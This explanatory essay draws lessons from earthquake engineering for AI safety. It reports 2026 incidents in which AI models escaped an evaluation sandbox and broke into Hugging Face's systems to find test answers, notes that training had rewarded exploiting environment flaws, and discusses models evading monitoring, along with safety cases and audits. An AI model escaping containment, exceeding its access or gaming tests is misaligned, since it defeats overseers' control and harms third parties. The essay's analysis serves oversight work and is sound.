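Before 1994, engineers considered welded steel frames among the safest structures in an earthquake. They expected the beams to bend permanently near their ends and absorb energy without breaking, a property called ductility. Codes therefore allow such a frame to be much weaker than it would need to be to withstand the full shaking undamaged. In the earlier example of an office with R = 8, the frame has to resist only an eighth of the force. The other seven-eighths depend on the frame bending as engineers expect.

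At Northridge many frames cracked instead. Inspectors reported fractures at the joints between beams and columns in more than 150 buildings, ranging from one to 26 storeys. None of these buildings collapsed, and some had so little visible damage that owners found the cracks only after removing ceilings and fireproofing. Researchers later concluded that some of the reported cracks were flaws left by the original welders, so the count overstates the damage the earthquake caused, though those flaws had also escaped inspection.

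The fractures had several causes. The usual welding material was brittle, and welders left a steel strip behind the joint that acted as a notch where a crack could start. Beams were often stronger than specified, so they put more force on the welds before bending. Engineers had also come to use fewer, larger beams. They relied on tests from around 1970 on beams about 45–60 cm deep, but many later buildings had beams about 90 cm deep, with thicker steel and larger welds. Shortly before the earthquake, researchers in Texas published tests in which similar joints broke early.

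California's engineering organisations and universities then spent six years on a FEMA-funded research programme. They tested more than 100 full-size joints by bending them back and forth. In one successful new design, the builder cuts away part of the beam near each end, so that the beam bends there before the force on the weld gets high enough to break it.

For the frames that rely most on ductility, US rules now require a type of joint that has passed tests, or the designer must test the joint for the project. In the test, the joint must bend through an angle of about 2.3 degrees and still carry at least 80% of the beam's full bending strength. Previously, the rules accepted a standard joint because engineers believed it was ductile. Requiring buildings to be designed for a larger earthquake force would have been a poor substitute for testing the joints, because the required force had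 not been the main problem.

### A test environment that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI relied on the untested isolation of a test environment while measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off filters that would have stopped them, because otherwise the test would have underestimated their ability. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test. OpenAI found no sign that the models had a goal beyond a good score.

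Turning off the filters was reasonable, but it left isolation as the main protection. Monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, because OpenAI had concentrated it on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs. Testing a model's most dangerous abilities can itself cause harm outside the laboratory, unlike breaking a steel joint in a test.

OpenAI also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen models reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment, which could have made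 the behaviour more likely.

Such signs are easier to recognise afterwards, because a large company gets many alerts that turn out to be harmless. But seeing models reach the internet was direct evidence against the claim that they were isolated. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests.

### Arguing that a system is safe

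After the breach, OpenAI began to ask for a written argument before risky training could continue, as set out in its September guidelines. This applied the idea of a safety case to training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

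A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training are meant to work. The team responsible for a training run argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, and the first team has to reply. Senior research and safety leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A new security flaw that might invalidate the argument is also supposed to pause every affected run.

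This procedure would probably have helped before the breach. Someone assigned to argue against the claim of isolation would have had a reason to look for the earlier sightings, and staff would have had to explain why those sightings did not undermine the claim. But the person who writes the dissent and everyone with a veto work for the same company.

Bloomfield and Rushby helped pioneer safety cases decades before AI companies took them up. They think assurance for AI can go wrong in three main ways: developers can address the wrong risks, use methods that are too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in building a case. A team that sets out to show its model is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. They therefore want every case to record specific doubts, which developers must either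 refute or openly accept as remaining risk. They would also welcome separate cases that argue the opposite conclusion.

A good safety case estimates the risk from a system and says how confident the developer is in that estimate. The confidence can matter more. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious failure in a year, and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in 100. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. That is 50 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering the claimed figure to one in a million would hardly change the total, but raising the confidence to 99% would cut it by about four-fifths.

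High confidence is hard to get for AI. Aircraft engineers understand how their software works, so they can check it against a specification. AI developers don't understand their models in this way and have to rely on tests of behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to check that software met its requirements. The errors were in the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. AI developers may have both problems, because they can't fully specify what a general-purpose model will do or verify that it does it.

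When nobody can fully check a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding it with simpler ones that people can. In 2024 they criticized the AI frameworks they had read for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. This criticism applies less to OpenAI now. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, restricts what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors it for anything unusual. Isolation and monitoring matter most during research, when the company doesn't yet trust the model's training. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it and another before public release.

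OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways out of the isolation. This is the developers' best answer to the steel-frame problem, because they no longer assume that a barrier holds and keep attacking it as models improve. After Northridge, engineers could stop testing joints once they had designs that worked, but developers have to keep testing because the next model may break a barrier that held against the last one.

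The isolation failed again on September 20, two months after the first breach, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time another layer, the monitoring system, detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide.

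Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that layers of protection fail independently. Suppose a model escapes its isolation in 1% of dangerous situations, and monitoring misses 5% of escapes. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 0.05% of these situations. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice. If monitoring misses half of such a model's escapes, the figure is 0.5%, ten times as high. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Related models could then share a blind spot, so a developer should measure how often one layer fails when another already has.

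### Inspectors chosen by the builder

On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5, struck southern Turkey and northern Syria about nine hours apart. More than 53,000 people died in Turkey alone. Around the city of Antakya, instruments recorded shaking above the code's 475-year design level and, for buildings of some heights, above the 2,475-year level. Such shaking is expected to cause heavy damage even to buildings that follow every rule. But across much of the affected region the shaking was near or below the design level. In Adana, about 100 km from the rupture, it was much weaker, yet several apartment blocks collapsed and killed hundreds of people.

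Turkey had had a modern code since 1998, but many buildings were older. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that 98% of the collapsed buildings dated from before 1999. About half of the region's buildings dated from after 2000, so if his figure was right, an older building was roughly 50 times as likely to collapse as a newer one. His government had reason to emphasise age, since it had been in power when most of the newer buildings were built. Some of those failed too, including a luxury block of about 250 flats in Antakya, completed a decade earlier, which fell over and killed hundreds.

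Under a 2001 law, private firms inspected construction in 19 of Turkey's 81 provinces, and from 2011 in all of them. Builders could in effect choose their inspection firm, so a strict firm risked losing customers. In 2019 the government began to assign firms at random, but most of the buildings that the 2023 earthquakes would shake were already standing, and their concrete hid any missing steel.

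Owners could also get official approval without making a building safer. In 2018 the government let them pay a fee to register buildings that broke planning or construction rules. An owner had to take responsibility for the building's earthquake safety, but no engineer had to check it. Pelin Pınar Giritlioğlu, of Turkey's Chamber of City Planners, said that up to 75,000 buildings in the earthquake zone had received such amnesties. This doesn't show how many collapsed. Some owners may only have enclosed a balcony, while others had added whole storeys.

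Outside AI evaluators have been in a position somewhat like that of the Turkish inspectors before 2019. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post before it was published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and decided which non-public information it could disclose. METR needed this access to do the work. But readers can't tell whether a report is mild because the model is safe or because unfavorable information was left out.

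Two companies loosened these limits in the autumn. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI also set out procedures for disputes, for interviews with employees, and for conflicts of interest, including waiting periods.

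Embedded evaluators can examine problems while they are still visible. A building inspector has to see the steel before workers pour the concrete, and an evaluator similarly learns more from training records and ignored alerts than from a finished model. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report already showed the value of this access, because METR saw examples missing from the public version that made the company's monitoring look weaker. Still, each company decides whom to admit and how far their work extends, and it could end the arrangement, which may make evaluators more reluctant to publish harsh findings.

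Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, under a law signed in July 2026. The audits will be yearly from 2028. A company can't cancel an audit because it disliked the last one, but it could look for a lenient auditor unless the state limits its choice. Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after documenting Fable 5.1, so one audit may cover several models that customers no longer use. Evaluators inside the company could catch a problem sooner, and auditors could then check whether the company had acted on it.

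An audit also can't show much if the requirement is too weak. A company that promises "sufficient" safeguards and keeps that promise will pass, much as a building granted amnesty had valid papers. Similarly, if the rules let a developer reduce its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, the developer could remain compliant while the risk rose. An auditor would have to report both whether the company followed its own procedure and how well the safeguards work.

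### Old buildings and released models

A new code normally applies only to new buildings. Los Angeles County stopped allowing ordinary unreinforced brick buildings after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, but the city of Los Angeles didn't order owners to strengthen the existing ones until 1981. In 2015, the city gave owners of wooden apartment blocks with weak ground floors, often used for parking, seven years to strengthen them, and gave owners of brittle concrete buildings 25 years.

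Those deadlines greatly affect the risk to the people inside. If a weak building has a 0.2% chance of collapse each year, it has a 1.4% chance of collapsing within seven years and a 4.9% chance within 25. The city had reasons to allow the time, since work on a concrete tower can cost the owner millions of dollars and force out tenants, all for protection that may not be needed for a century.

Governments also find it hard to keep to such schedules. New Zealand passed a law in 2016 that gave owners of its weakest buildings between 7.5 and 35 years to act, depending mainly on the local hazard. In 2024 it added four years to deadlines that had not yet passed, and in 2025 the government announced plans to exempt many buildings. In California, a 2018 bill would have made cities and counties list potentially vulnerable buildings, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. According to Structure magazine,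 the list would have included many steel frames approved before the building code incorporated lessons from the Northridge earthquake.

AI developers can add safeguards to old models much more easily if they run the models on their own servers. They can add a new filter for every customer on the same day, or withdraw the model. They lose this ability when they release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people delete the old one. Theft of the weights has the same result, which is one reason safeguard levels include security.

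Suppose a developer discovers that a model adds 0.1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If the model is hosted and the developer withdraws it within a month, the added risk is about 0.008%. If the weights are public and the danger lasts for ten years, the added risk is about 1%, or 120 times as much. The danger may change over that time, because society may improve its defences against what an old model can do, but users may also find tools and techniques that make the same model more capable. Unlike public weights, a building doesn't get copied, and its owner can eventually demolish it.

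The closest equivalent to a retrofit for released weights is to strengthen whatever people might use them to attack. For example, software companies can fix flaws before a freely available model is good enough to find them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which those protecting computer systems have a temporary advantage. OpenAI sells access to models that defenders would use, so it gains if governments accept this argument, but the order it recommends is right because fixing a flaw is much less useful after criminals can find it automatically.

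Released weights help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used their own open models to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened, without needing another company's permission or depending on its filters. A ban on all releases would give up such benefits even for models that pose little danger, so the stricter standard should apply only to models near a dangerous capability threshold. The developer of such a model could first offer it only through its own servers, then release the weights after months of use and outside testing if nobody had found a serious problem.
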